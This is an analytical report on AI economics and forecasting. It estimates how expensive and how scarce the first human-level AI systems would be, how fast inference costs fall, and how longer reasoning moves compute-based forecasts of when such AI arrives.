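The available evidence doesn't settle which kind of task AI will master last. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported tests of six leading models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its benchmark index. Since benchmarks favour problems where reasoning helps most, this is weak evidence that some of the remaining obstacles are tasks where reasoning helps less.

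The contribution of longer reasoning has also varied by task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly benchmark scores rise, with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast at a constant cost. Higher spending mattered much less for competition mathematics and software engineering, where they suggest reinforcement learning may have raised scores without directly increasing the cost of inference.

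Developers have been willing to pay for inference when it improves results. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, according to a figure that Gundlach and colleagues cite. This was a demonstration, and few people would have paid that much for the solution to a puzzle.

The example also raises the question of when a capability has arrived. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, distinguishes between the score a model reaches once further spending brings little improvement and the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. Someone who dates human-level AI by the best score at any price will put its arrival earlier, when there are few instances, than someone who waits until it costs no more than an expert. By the later date, the same total spending would run ten times as many instances as at Greenblatt's cost.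 People therefore disagree about how many systems there will be at arrival partly because they disagree about how much a system may cost for human-level AI to count as having arrived.

### What agents cost compared with people

The compute used for a task can grow because the task is bigger or because the AI now costs more relative to a person doing the same work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against confusing the two. An agent that uses 20 times as much compute to do 20 times as much work costs no more per instance. The number of instances falls only if the cost rises relative to human labour.

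Ord raises the same issue in a later essay on the cost of AI agents. Over seven years, the number of parameters in the leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold, while the tasks became much longer. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also tripled, the cost for an agent to do an hour's worth of human work would stay the same.

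He found that this cost rises steeply as a model approaches the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours, a ninefold increase (own arithmetic). At the limit of its range, on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, o3 cost about $350 per hour, which is more than a person would have charged. It also failed half the time at that limit. If its owner could recognise failures and try again, each hour of successful work would cost about $700 (own arithmetic).

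This is the best evidence that the first human-level systems will be expensive, because human-level AI will by definition first appear at the limit of some model's ability. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar trend in benchmarks, where the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Each benchmark's questions stayed the same, so larger tasks can't explain the increase, although the later models also answered more questions correctly.

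More recent prices show that good models can still be cheap on tasks they can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which made it one of the most expensive models available. That amount pays for less than four and a half minutes of a professional's time at $50 an hour (own arithmetic). If the professional would need longer than that for a task and the model gets it right, the model is cheaper. AI therefore seems to cost more than people only on the hardest tasks, so a system's average cost depends heavily on how many of those it does.

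### How scarce compute will be

Given the chip shortage of 2026, a developer plausibly couldn't buy 100 times as much hardware quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as the cost of highly capable models fell, so few chips may be idle even as AI gets cheaper.

However, the world has enough compute to run large numbers of ordinary agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI argued in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming. Is there work for them?* that the chips being installed could support more agents than the United States has workers. Human-level instances could still be few at first if each needs far more compute than an ordinary agent. If the hardware could run 200 million agents, and one human-level instance took as much compute as 1,000 of them, the same hardware could run 200,000 human-level instances (own arithmetic).

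The initial number of instances also depends on the date, and Greenblatt limits his argument mainly to short timelines. If spending on compute kept tripling every year for five years longer than he assumed, the same system at the same cost would start with nearly 5 million instances instead of 20,000 (own arithmetic). His figure also leaves out any rise in the price of compute caused by demand for AI. If the price doubled, a fixed budget would buy half as many instances.

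### Many cheap systems or a few good ones

Even if a company could run 20,000 expert-level instances, it might choose not to. Greenblatt concedes that it could be better to use less compute on each task and complete more tasks, depending on how quickly the returns to inference compute diminish.

Suppose an AI's owner has a compute budget B, and each task has value v when the AI uses compute c on it. The owner can complete B/c tasks, worth B × v/c in total. Using more compute per task therefore raises the total value only if the value of each task grows by a larger proportion than the compute. If doubling the compute makes an answer 20% more valuable, the owner should do twice as many tasks instead, provided enough tasks are worth doing (own arithmetic). Benchmark scores usually rise much more slowly than compute, which favours systems that use less compute per task. But some work is worthless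 below a certain standard, and if only the systems that use more compute can reach it, the owner needs those.

A reader replying to Greenblatt gave an example in which the best AI costs ten times as much as a person, while a weaker one with at least ordinary human skill costs a hundredth as much. One instance of the best system would then cost as much as 1,000 instances of the weaker one. Tom's Hardware found a smaller gap in actual 2026 prices, with mid-tier models delivering 90% of the capability of the most expensive ones at a sixth of the cost.

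The value of six cheaper attempts depends on the job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the expensive system gets each step right 99% of the time, so it finishes the job in 82% of attempts. A cheaper system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job in only 36% of attempts, but six attempts cost the same as one by the expensive system and produce 2.2 finished jobs on average. If the cheaper system gets each step right only 80% of the time, six attempts produce an average of 0.07 finished jobs (own arithmetic). The comparison assumes that checking which attempts succeeded costs little.

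A company with a lot of routine work and some very hard problems would probably do best to use most of its chips for systems that need little compute and a few for the most capable systems, which need much more. There would then be even fewer top-level instances when such systems first arrive than the argument implies, though AI as a whole would already be doing a large amount of work.

Another reader objected that counting "human equivalents" can mislead when AI has different strengths from people. By the time AI is 10% better than experts at conceptual thinking, the reader argued, it might be ten times better at work it can do quickly and in parallel. Greenblatt agreed that comparative advantages matter, but replied that a system at least as good as top experts at practically everything can substitute for them everywhere, so the count is a lower bound on its contribution.

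### Why running costs fall

Epoch AI argues in its reply to Ord that the high cost of reasoning may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Better algorithms and hardware contribute to this, as do three changes that become easier once a capable model exists.

The best-known method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's successful chains of reasoning token by token, so it doesn't have to discover the strategies by trial and error. The smaller model also uses less compute per token because it has fewer parameters.

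Better training data and methods can also let a smaller model match an older, larger one without a teacher. The smaller model uses less compute for every token it processes, and usually less memory.

Models can also learn to reason more briefly. A developer can reward a model for reaching the right answer in fewer tokens, or train it on only the shortest successful chains. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much (own arithmetic), and the entire saving came from shorter reasoning.

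A company can sometimes replace its own most expensive model quickly. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 performs like Fable 5.1 on much of its work, at a lower price per token than the earlier Opus 5.

These savings have limits. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured cost reductions may be larger than the reductions for real work. And shorter reasoning can't help much with a task that requires many steps in the outside world, such as running a series of experiments.

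### How fast they fall

The most direct measurement comes from *The plunging price of thought*, which Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026) wrote for Epoch AI. They used five benchmarks, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists as competition mathematics, chess puzzles, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and a set of puzzles based on games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each point in time. They counted the cost of every token a model used, so a model with a low price per token but very long reasoning didn't look cheaper than it was.

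On average, the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for guessing. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold reduction.

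The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it. Roodman and Bye report that the cost falls 66% per quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but only 32% per quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. The first human-level systems will have only just reached that level, so the faster rate may apply to them. However, Pplware notes that the faster early decline appeared in only three of the five benchmarks.

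The early fall may also be partly due to pricing. A company that is the only one to offer a new capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman suggest this explanation but didn't test it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the cost of producing a capability need not fall as fast as its price. The difference matters for counting instances, because a company that halves its profit margin charges customers less but can't run any more copies on its chips.

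Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They estimated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price, using models and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, because any company can run them and competition leaves little room for a markup. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms.

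Like the Epoch AI researchers, they found that costs fall faster at higher levels of performance. Costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their software-engineering estimate is less certain because it uses only 19 models.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the slowest price decline. It measures the entire market instead of the cheapest model at each level, using over 21,000 list prices and estimating each model's capability from benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimate depends on which benchmarks are used to define capability. Leaving out six that showed signs of having leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated decline to about 29%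 a year.

Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell, but they don't contradict the Epoch AI estimate either. Zhu had only one measurement of the tokens each model used, from the middle of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest option in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu therefore concludes that the data can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

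| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman, newly reached scores | A benchmark question at a fixed score | 75-fold | 6 months |
| Emberson and Roodman, average | A benchmark question at a fixed score | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 12–17 months |
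| Emberson and Roodman, after two years | A benchmark question at a fixed score | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

For human-level AI, the cost of reaching a fixed score matters more than the average model's price, because someone who wants expert work done will look for the cheapest system that can do it. Before its larger study appeared, Epoch AI had also estimated that this cost falls roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. At the upper end of that range, a job that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

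Still, none of the benchmarks resembles a professional's job. A commenter on the article by Roodman and Bye expects the cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly, because it also covers retries, checking, and a person to approve the result. A system that matched a professional could do most of the checking itself, but that would still use tokens.

### How long the shortage could last

The number of instances grows as each one gets cheaper and as companies spend more on compute. If spending triples each year, Zhu's estimate implies that the number grows about 5-fold a year, and the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues implies 15- to 30-fold. Epoch AI's average, combined with the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's spending, implies about 50-fold. The table starts from Greenblatt's figure of 20,000 instances.

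| Growth per year | After three months | After one year | Time to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 30,000 | 100,000 | 2.4 years |
| 20-fold | 42,000 | 400,000 | 1.3 years |
| 50-fold | 53,000 | 1 million | 1 year |

These figures are this report's own calculations and assume that falling prices reflect falling costs. If developers couldn't get more chips and relied only on the threefold improvement a year from algorithms, reaching a million instances would take 3.6 years. The first system's cost matters just as much. If it cost the same as an expert instead of ten times as much, there would be 200,000 instances at the start, and at 20-fold growth a year the number would pass a million in about six months.

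Greenblatt expected the number of human-level systems to grow at least 20-fold a year. As evidence, he cited GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4 and which was perhaps as capable but roughly 100 times cheaper. He admits he picked a striking case, but he also expected AI to speed up research, and he thought the most compute-heavy uses of inference would be inefficient and therefore easy to improve.

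When a reader asked how long the shortage would last, Greenblatt replied that three months or less seemed plausible. The measured rates don't support so short a period. Even at the fastest average rate in the Epoch AI study, costs fall about threefold in three months, so a system that started at ten times an expert's cost would still cost more than three times as much as the expert. Going from 20,000 to a million in three months would require growth of about 6 million-fold a year (own arithmetic). Three months is plausible only if the first systems greatly speed up work on reducing their own cost, or if a developer already has a much cheaper model nearly ready.

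The shortage may also end in steps. Zhu found that models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper per year, and that two months in 2025 accounted for half of the total fall in quality-adjusted prices. In September 2025, the whole price change came from newly released models, and GPT-5 nano contributed the most. Quality-adjusted prices did not clearly fall from January to July 2026. The first human-level model might therefore stay expensive until a cheaper successor replaces it. In that case, the number of instances could stay near its starting level for months and then rise several-fold within weeks.

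On present evidence, going from 20,000 instances to a million would plausibly take one to two and a half years. The shorter half of that range seems more likely, because the cost of a given level of performance has fallen fastest when that level was new. Human-level AI would probably cost more than human labour for a shorter period. If it started at ten times an expert's cost, it would match that cost in about 11 months at Epoch AI's average rate of decline, or 17 months if costs fell fivefold per year.

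### Scarce superhuman systems

The reader who asked how long the shortage would last thought a three-month shortage would hardly matter. Greenblatt disagreed, because once expert-level AI becomes cheap, a developer can spend what it used to cost on something better.

If the cost of an expert-level instance has fallen 100-fold, a developer can give each instance 100 times as much inference compute for the original price. Under Ord's rule, this is equivalent to using about 25 times as much training compute. Chips that could run 2 million expert-level instances could instead run 20,000 at the higher level, or some mixture of the two (own arithmetic). There would then be many human-level systems and a small number of substantially superhuman ones, which Greenblatt thinks could pose additional risks.

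This requires that extra inference still helps above human level, but many models stop improving after a certain amount of reasoning. Extra inference did help in Go, where search took AlphaGo Zero's final network from about professional level to far above the best human players. The same chips could have run a great many professional-level players or a few superhuman ones.

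## The net effect on the date of human-level AI

Longer reasoning lets the first human-level systems arrive earlier but makes them scarce. How much earlier depends on how long larger training runs and better algorithms would have taken to reach human level without it. A developer that accepts a very expensive system gains little time if the wait would have been a few months, but could gain several years if it would have been a decade.

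### The arrival condition

A developer can build human-level AI once the following holds:

- Physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency × gain from reasoning ≥ requirement

The requirement is the training compute needed to reach human-level AI with a reference year's algorithms and without long reasoning. The gain from reasoning is the factor by which longer reasoning reduces this requirement, after accounting for the compute used to teach the model to reason.

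Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Let the gap be the number of OOMs by which the requirement exceeds today's effective compute, let g be the OOMs that longer reasoning saves, and let c and a be the OOMs by which physical compute and algorithmic efficiency grow each year. Then:

- Years until arrival = (gap − g) ÷ (c + a)

Suppose the gap is five OOMs, physical compute grows fivefold a year (c = 0.70) and efficiency grows threefold a year (a = 0.48). Human-level AI then arrives in 4.3 years if models do not reason for longer. Each row of the table has one assumption changed.

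| Change | Years until arrival |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| Longer reasoning saves 1.4 OOMs | 3.1 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 2.9 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold | 5.7 |
| Requirement three OOMs lower | 1.7 |
| Requirement three OOMs higher | 6.8 |

These figures are this report's own calculations. A saving of 1.4 OOMs moves the date by 1.2 years whether the gap is two OOMs or eight. A change in a growth rate has a larger effect when the gap is larger, because it compounds over more years.

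Uncertainty about the compute requirement outweighs everything else in the table, and an error of three OOMs in either direction is realistic. Matthew Barnett, who published a compute-based forecasting framework in 2023, centred his estimate on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gave it a standard deviation of about three OOMs. One reader thought that about 10²⁹ FLOP, four OOMs more than GPT-4, would be enough. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) ran his model with two distributions for the requirement. In the median simulation, AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2043 if the median requirement was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and by 2034 if it was about 10³¹ FLOP.

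Slower growth in compute may also slow algorithmic progress, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency only 1.57-fold, the rate Patel and Han measured in small experiments, closing the five-OOM gap would take 8.4 years instead of 5.7 (own arithmetic).

A single value of g also hides differences between tasks. Suppose that proving theorems requires 10³² FLOP and longer reasoning reduces this by 1.4 OOMs, while judging what will persuade a client requires 10^31.5 FLOP with or without longer reasoning. Without longer reasoning, human-level AI requires 10³² FLOP, because it must be able to prove theorems. With it, proving theorems requires only 10^30.6 FLOP, but human-level AI still requires 10^31.5 FLOP, because it must also be able to judge clients. Longer reasoning therefore lowers the requirement for human-level AI by half an OOM,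 which brings the date forward by about five months at the growth rates above (own arithmetic).

### Two years earlier, with 500 times fewer instances

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier sections can show how the date of human-level AI and the number of systems change together. Suppose, for illustration, that this model is human-level when it writes ten tokens per second. Training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cluster that trains it in 100 days can then run about 690,000 instances at that speed.

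By Ord's rule, a model trained with a 25th of the compute would be just as capable if it reasoned 100 times as long. By the Chinchilla rule, this smaller model has 200 billion parameters, so each task takes 20 times as much compute as before. Its training cluster is also a 25th of the size, so the cluster can run a 500th as many instances.

Suppose the developer's cluster is just large enough to train the smaller model today and grows fivefold a year, and the developer trains a new model every year with the same algorithms. Each new model needs less reasoning than the last to reach human level.

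| Year | Parameters | Tokens per second for one instance | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 billion | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 450 billion | 100 | 31,000 |
| 2 | 1 trillion | 10 | 690,000 |

The figures in this example are this report's own calculations. Without longer reasoning, the developer would have no human-level instances until year 2, when it would have 690,000. With longer reasoning, it would have 1,400 instances two years earlier and the same 690,000 in year 2, because by then it could train the larger model anyway.

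The number of instances grows about 22-fold a year. Hardware growth accounts for a factor of five, and replacing the model accounts for the rest. A developer that bought the same hardware but kept running the first model would have only 35,000 instances in year 2. The recovery in numbers therefore depends on the developer continuing to train larger models after it has a human-level one.

### If running the first systems slows training

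The developer might prefer to use its chips to run the human-level system it already has. If it permanently gives inference half of the compute it would have used for training, it reaches each size of training run about five months late, since fivefold annual growth doubles compute in that time. This is a one-time delay, and the number of instances catches up soon afterwards.

A lasting fall in the cluster's growth rate has a larger effect, and in that case longer reasoning does reduce the number of human-level systems at a given date. Suppose the cluster grows threefold a year instead of fivefold because the developer spends money on running its system instead of buying more training chips. In year 2, the developer's largest model still needs about 43 tokens per second to match a person, and the cluster can run about 97,000 instances. That is a seventh of the 690,000 the developer would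 have had without longer reasoning, a number the cluster now reaches only after 2.9 years (own arithmetic).

The effect could also go the other way, because human-level AI should earn money, even if only on the most valuable problems, and investors would presumably pay for more chips once they had seen it work. If growth rose to sixfold a year, the developer would reach the trillion-parameter model in 1.8 years (own arithmetic). The leading companies' record favours this outcome. Epoch AI's spending figures show that Anthropic's compute kept growing rapidly while it served more and more users. So far, selling inference seems to have helped pay for growth in training compute rather than replaced it. But Anthropic's customers were buying work that was worth more to them than it cost, and a system that costs ten times as much as an expert would have fewer customers.

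### How far the date moves

The two-year gain assumes that algorithmic efficiency does not improve, so it overstates the importance of longer reasoning. The table varies the exchange rate, the growth of training compute and the growth of efficiency, with the increase in inference compute fixed at 100-fold. The last column gives the factor by which longer reasoning reduces the number of instances that the smallest sufficient cluster can run when human-level AI arrives.

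| Exchange rate | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years earlier | Reduction in instances at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5-fold | none | 2.0 | 500-fold |
| 0.4 | 5-fold | none | 1.1 | 250-fold |
| 0.9 | 5-fold | none | 2.6 | 800-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.2 | 260-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 10-fold | 0.8 | 190-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 1.4 | 230-fold |
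| 0.7 | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 | 210-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.5-fold | none | 3.5 | 500-fold |

These calculations are this report's own, and they assume that algorithmic gains save parameters and data equally. Most measurements fall roughly between the exchange rates of 0.4 and 0.9.

Training compute may grow less than fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At either rate, if efficiency triples each year, using 100 times as much inference compute brings human-level AI forward by about a year and a half.

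Longer reasoning affects the date of human-level AI most if the growth of training runs or the progress of algorithms stalls, because growth in effective compute then takes longer to provide the same saving. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer can do without the longer reasoning by waiting 14 months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms don't improve, the developer has to wait three and a half years.

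The number of instances at arrival falls by a factor of at least 100 in every row, because each instance needs 100 times as many tokens. Better algorithms reduce the difference somewhat, because they let the developer train the ordinary model on a smaller cluster, which can run fewer instances of that model when it arrives.

### The acceleration of 2024

The calculation so far treats the gain from reasoning as a one-time saving. If the gain instead grows every year, its growth belongs in the formula's denominator with the growth of compute and algorithms, and the date can move much earlier. Released models give some evidence about whether the gain is growing.

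The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, or roughly 90% faster. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

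These dates roughly match the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Something else may have contributed, or the estimated date may be imprecise. Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the slower rate depends partly on those scores.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested the explanation more directly with four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write working code. It proceeded in three steps:

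1. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data. They ranged from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.
2. It checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.
3. It added the next observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the check.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The study therefore supports both a one-time jump and a faster rate of improvement. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study can't establish the exact rate.

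Epoch AI's ECI data give a rough size for both the one-time step and the faster progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without reasoning scored 135.2. The best score of non-reasoning models had been rising by 6 points a year, so the 7.5-point gap equaled about 15 months of progress at that rate (own arithmetic). Since September 2024, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year. Over two years, that rate adds 16 points more than the old rate would have, about twice the size of the step.

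People disagree about whether that rate will last. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst suggested that the acceleration is temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Reinforcement learning, which began at about 1% of pre-training compute, fits this description.

If this were the whole explanation, progress should have slowed from the second half of 2025, as reinforcement learning approached parity with pre-training. It hadn't slowed by mid-2026. The best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (own arithmetic). This makes a temporary acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out, because models are released months after they are trained.

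Growth in inference alone can't sustain the higher rate. Suppose the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models reflect 15-fold annual growth in effective compute. A gain of 14 points a year would then require about 550-fold annual growth, so reasoning would have to contribute a factor of 37 every year. By Ord's rule, inference compute per task would have to grow about 170-fold each year. The world's capacity to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If developers used all of that growth to let a fixed number of tasks run longer, the effect would equal that of 2.9 times as much training compute (own arithmetic). So most of the faster progress must have come from better training, better data and other improvements that arrived at about the same time. Epoch AI similarly notes that companies expanded inference, made heavier use of reinforcement learning and began to produce reasoning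 tokens within the same few months.

The speed-up may also not extend to all the skills that human-level AI requires. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for, shows no acceleration. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If the tasks that AI learns last are more like WeirdML than competition mathematics, the older, slower rate of progress may better predict when human-level AI arrives.

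*General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, raises a more basic objection by comparing the ECI to IQ. The size of one point depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. People also choose benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the accelerations in the ECI and in METR's time horizon could share a measurement error instead of confirming each other. The objection is a good reason not to treat 14 points as exactly 2.3 times as much progress as 6. It is weaker against the step in December 2024, when o1 clearly outscored ordinary models of the time on the same index.

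Even if the faster rate continues, reasoning may no longer be the cause. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled as AI took on more of the research. The overall trend could therefore stay steady while gains from reasoning shrink and gains from AI's research work replace them.

### Counting reasoning twice

A forecaster can include reasoning as a separate factor or extrapolate a trend that already contains it. Doing both counts reasoning twice and makes the forecast date too early.

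Trends in capability already include the effect of reasoning, because the recent models they are based on reason. If human-level AI corresponded to 190 points on the ECI (an invented figure, since nobody knows the right one), Claude Fable 5, which had 162.5 points in June 2026, would be 27.5 points short. The best model would close that gap in about two years at 14 points a year, or in 4.6 years at the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, a difference of 2.6 years. A forecaster who subtracted another two years from the shorter estimate to account for longer reasoning would count the effect of reasoning twice, and would wrongly date human-level AI to the release of Claude Fable 5 (own arithmetic).

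The same applies to task horizons. According to Globaia, METR's measurements rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. The recent part of that trend comes from agents that reason at length. Extending the trend assumes that its causes will continue, including growth in the number of tokens an agent uses. If scarce compute stops token budgets from growing, the trend could slow even if training keeps improving as before.

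Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are easier to misuse because they seem to concern only training. The threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 covers pre-training up to 2023, so a forecaster can multiply it by a separate gain from reasoning. Ho's later guess of about tenfold covers all stages of training and already includes much of the benefit of reasoning models, so multiplying it by the same gain would count that part twice. The table applies both estimates to the gap of five orders of magnitude, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

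| Efficiency growth per year | Separate gain from reasoning | Years until arrival (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, pre-training only | 1.4 OOMs | 3.1 |
| 10-fold, all stages | none | 2.9 |
| 10-fold, all stages | 1.4 OOMs | 2.1 |

The two consistent methods nearly agree, while counting reasoning twice takes off another ten months or so.

The starting point can cause the same mistake. The best models of 2026 already reason for thousands or millions of tokens, so a forecaster who measures the gap to human-level AI from what these models can do should count only the gain from additional reasoning. Much of the time that reasoning can save may therefore have been saved already. Performance that a forecaster had expected in 2026 without reasoning arrived in 2024 or 2025, which has already shortened the remaining distance to human-level AI.

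### How forecasts treat these factors

The main compute-based forecasts predate reasoning models, and only some allow for them; Davidson's does so explicitly. In his model, effective compute is the product of software quality, computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run. Leaving aside any help from AI, he expected this product to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by about 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest run used as big a share of the world's chips as it could.

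He then lets runtime computation replace some of the training. One of his examples is an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. Including them in the model brought the date forward by about five years.

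This is much more than the year or two in the tables above, mainly because growth is slower in Davidson's model. Saving two OOMs brings the date forward by five years if growth is 0.4 OOMs a year, but by only 1.7 years if growth is 15-fold a year (own arithmetic). Davidson deliberately assumed that software for training AGI would double in quality only every two and a half years, or improve 1.3-fold a year, and wrote that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Most later estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency are well above his figure. Using them would make his date earlier and runtime compute less important.

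Davidson's version of the trade also leaves many instances. If training AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the world will by then have enough hardware to run about 10 trillion copies. A developer could instead train a model with 10³⁴ FLOP and give it the compute that would otherwise run 100 billion AGIs. Davidson supposes that the result might equal the work of one billion AGIs. Long reasoning would then reduce the number of effective workers a hundredfold, but there would still be more of them than any country has. This large number depends on Davidson's very high training requirement. If the requirement were around 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundredfold reduction could leave only thousands of instances.

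One critic of the model doubts that the trade would be available in practice. If businesses find it difficult and costly to fit AI into their work, they may want only systems that are cheap to run, and a more expensive system would go unused even if it could do the work. This objection matters for Davidson's date because he asks when AI could profitably automate all tasks. It matters less for the date when human-level AI first exists, because a single demonstration would be enough to show that it does.

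Davidson's results also depend heavily on the compute requirement. With requirements of 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ FLOP, and correspondingly larger gaps between partial and full automation, his model gives 2038, 2044 and 2050. With the same requirements, Bio Anchors, an earlier model by Ajeya Cotra that assumes steadier growth, gives 2043, 2050 and 2062. Six OOMs of uncertainty therefore shift the date by 12 years in Davidson's model and 19 in Bio Anchors, while allowing runtime compute to replace training compute shifts it by only five years. Davidson's range is narrower because he expects partly capable AI to speed up the remaining research.

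Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained the model to a wider audience, raises a more general doubt. With so many adjustable parameters, a forecaster can, perhaps without noticing, keep revising them until the result matches what people already believe. Davidson's date of 2043 matched the common view at the time. The blog doesn't accuse him of this, but the possibility is a reason to trust the model more for how changing one assumption affects the date than for the date itself. Astral Codex Ten also considered his guess of about 2034 for when investors would recognise AI's potential far too late, and spending in 2026 has confirmed this.

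Barnett's framework has four main quantities: the training compute required, the growth in spending, the growth in computing power per dollar, and algorithmic progress. It has no separate term for inference, so a user who wants to include longer reasoning has to either count it as algorithmic progress or lower the training compute requirement, but not both.

Barnett's own forecast also depends heavily on factors outside the framework. He expected AI capable of transforming the economy within about 15 years of 2023 if nothing intervened. After allowing for regulation, war, slow progress in robotics and errors in the model, he put his median 20 to 30 years away. These adjustments moved his median by at least five years, more than longer reasoning does in any row of the table above. He at first gave such AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030, compared with about 28% in the version of Davidson's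 model with the lower requirement. He later raised his figure to 18%, mostly because the tool he used to draw the distribution had represented his view poorly.

Ord expects progress to slow from 2027, as reinforcement learning and inference become expensive to scale up further. A reader of his essays replied that progress would still be fast by ordinary standards. Even if investment in AI only grew as fast as the economy, effective compute would increase tenfold every 1.6 years if algorithms improved threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold.

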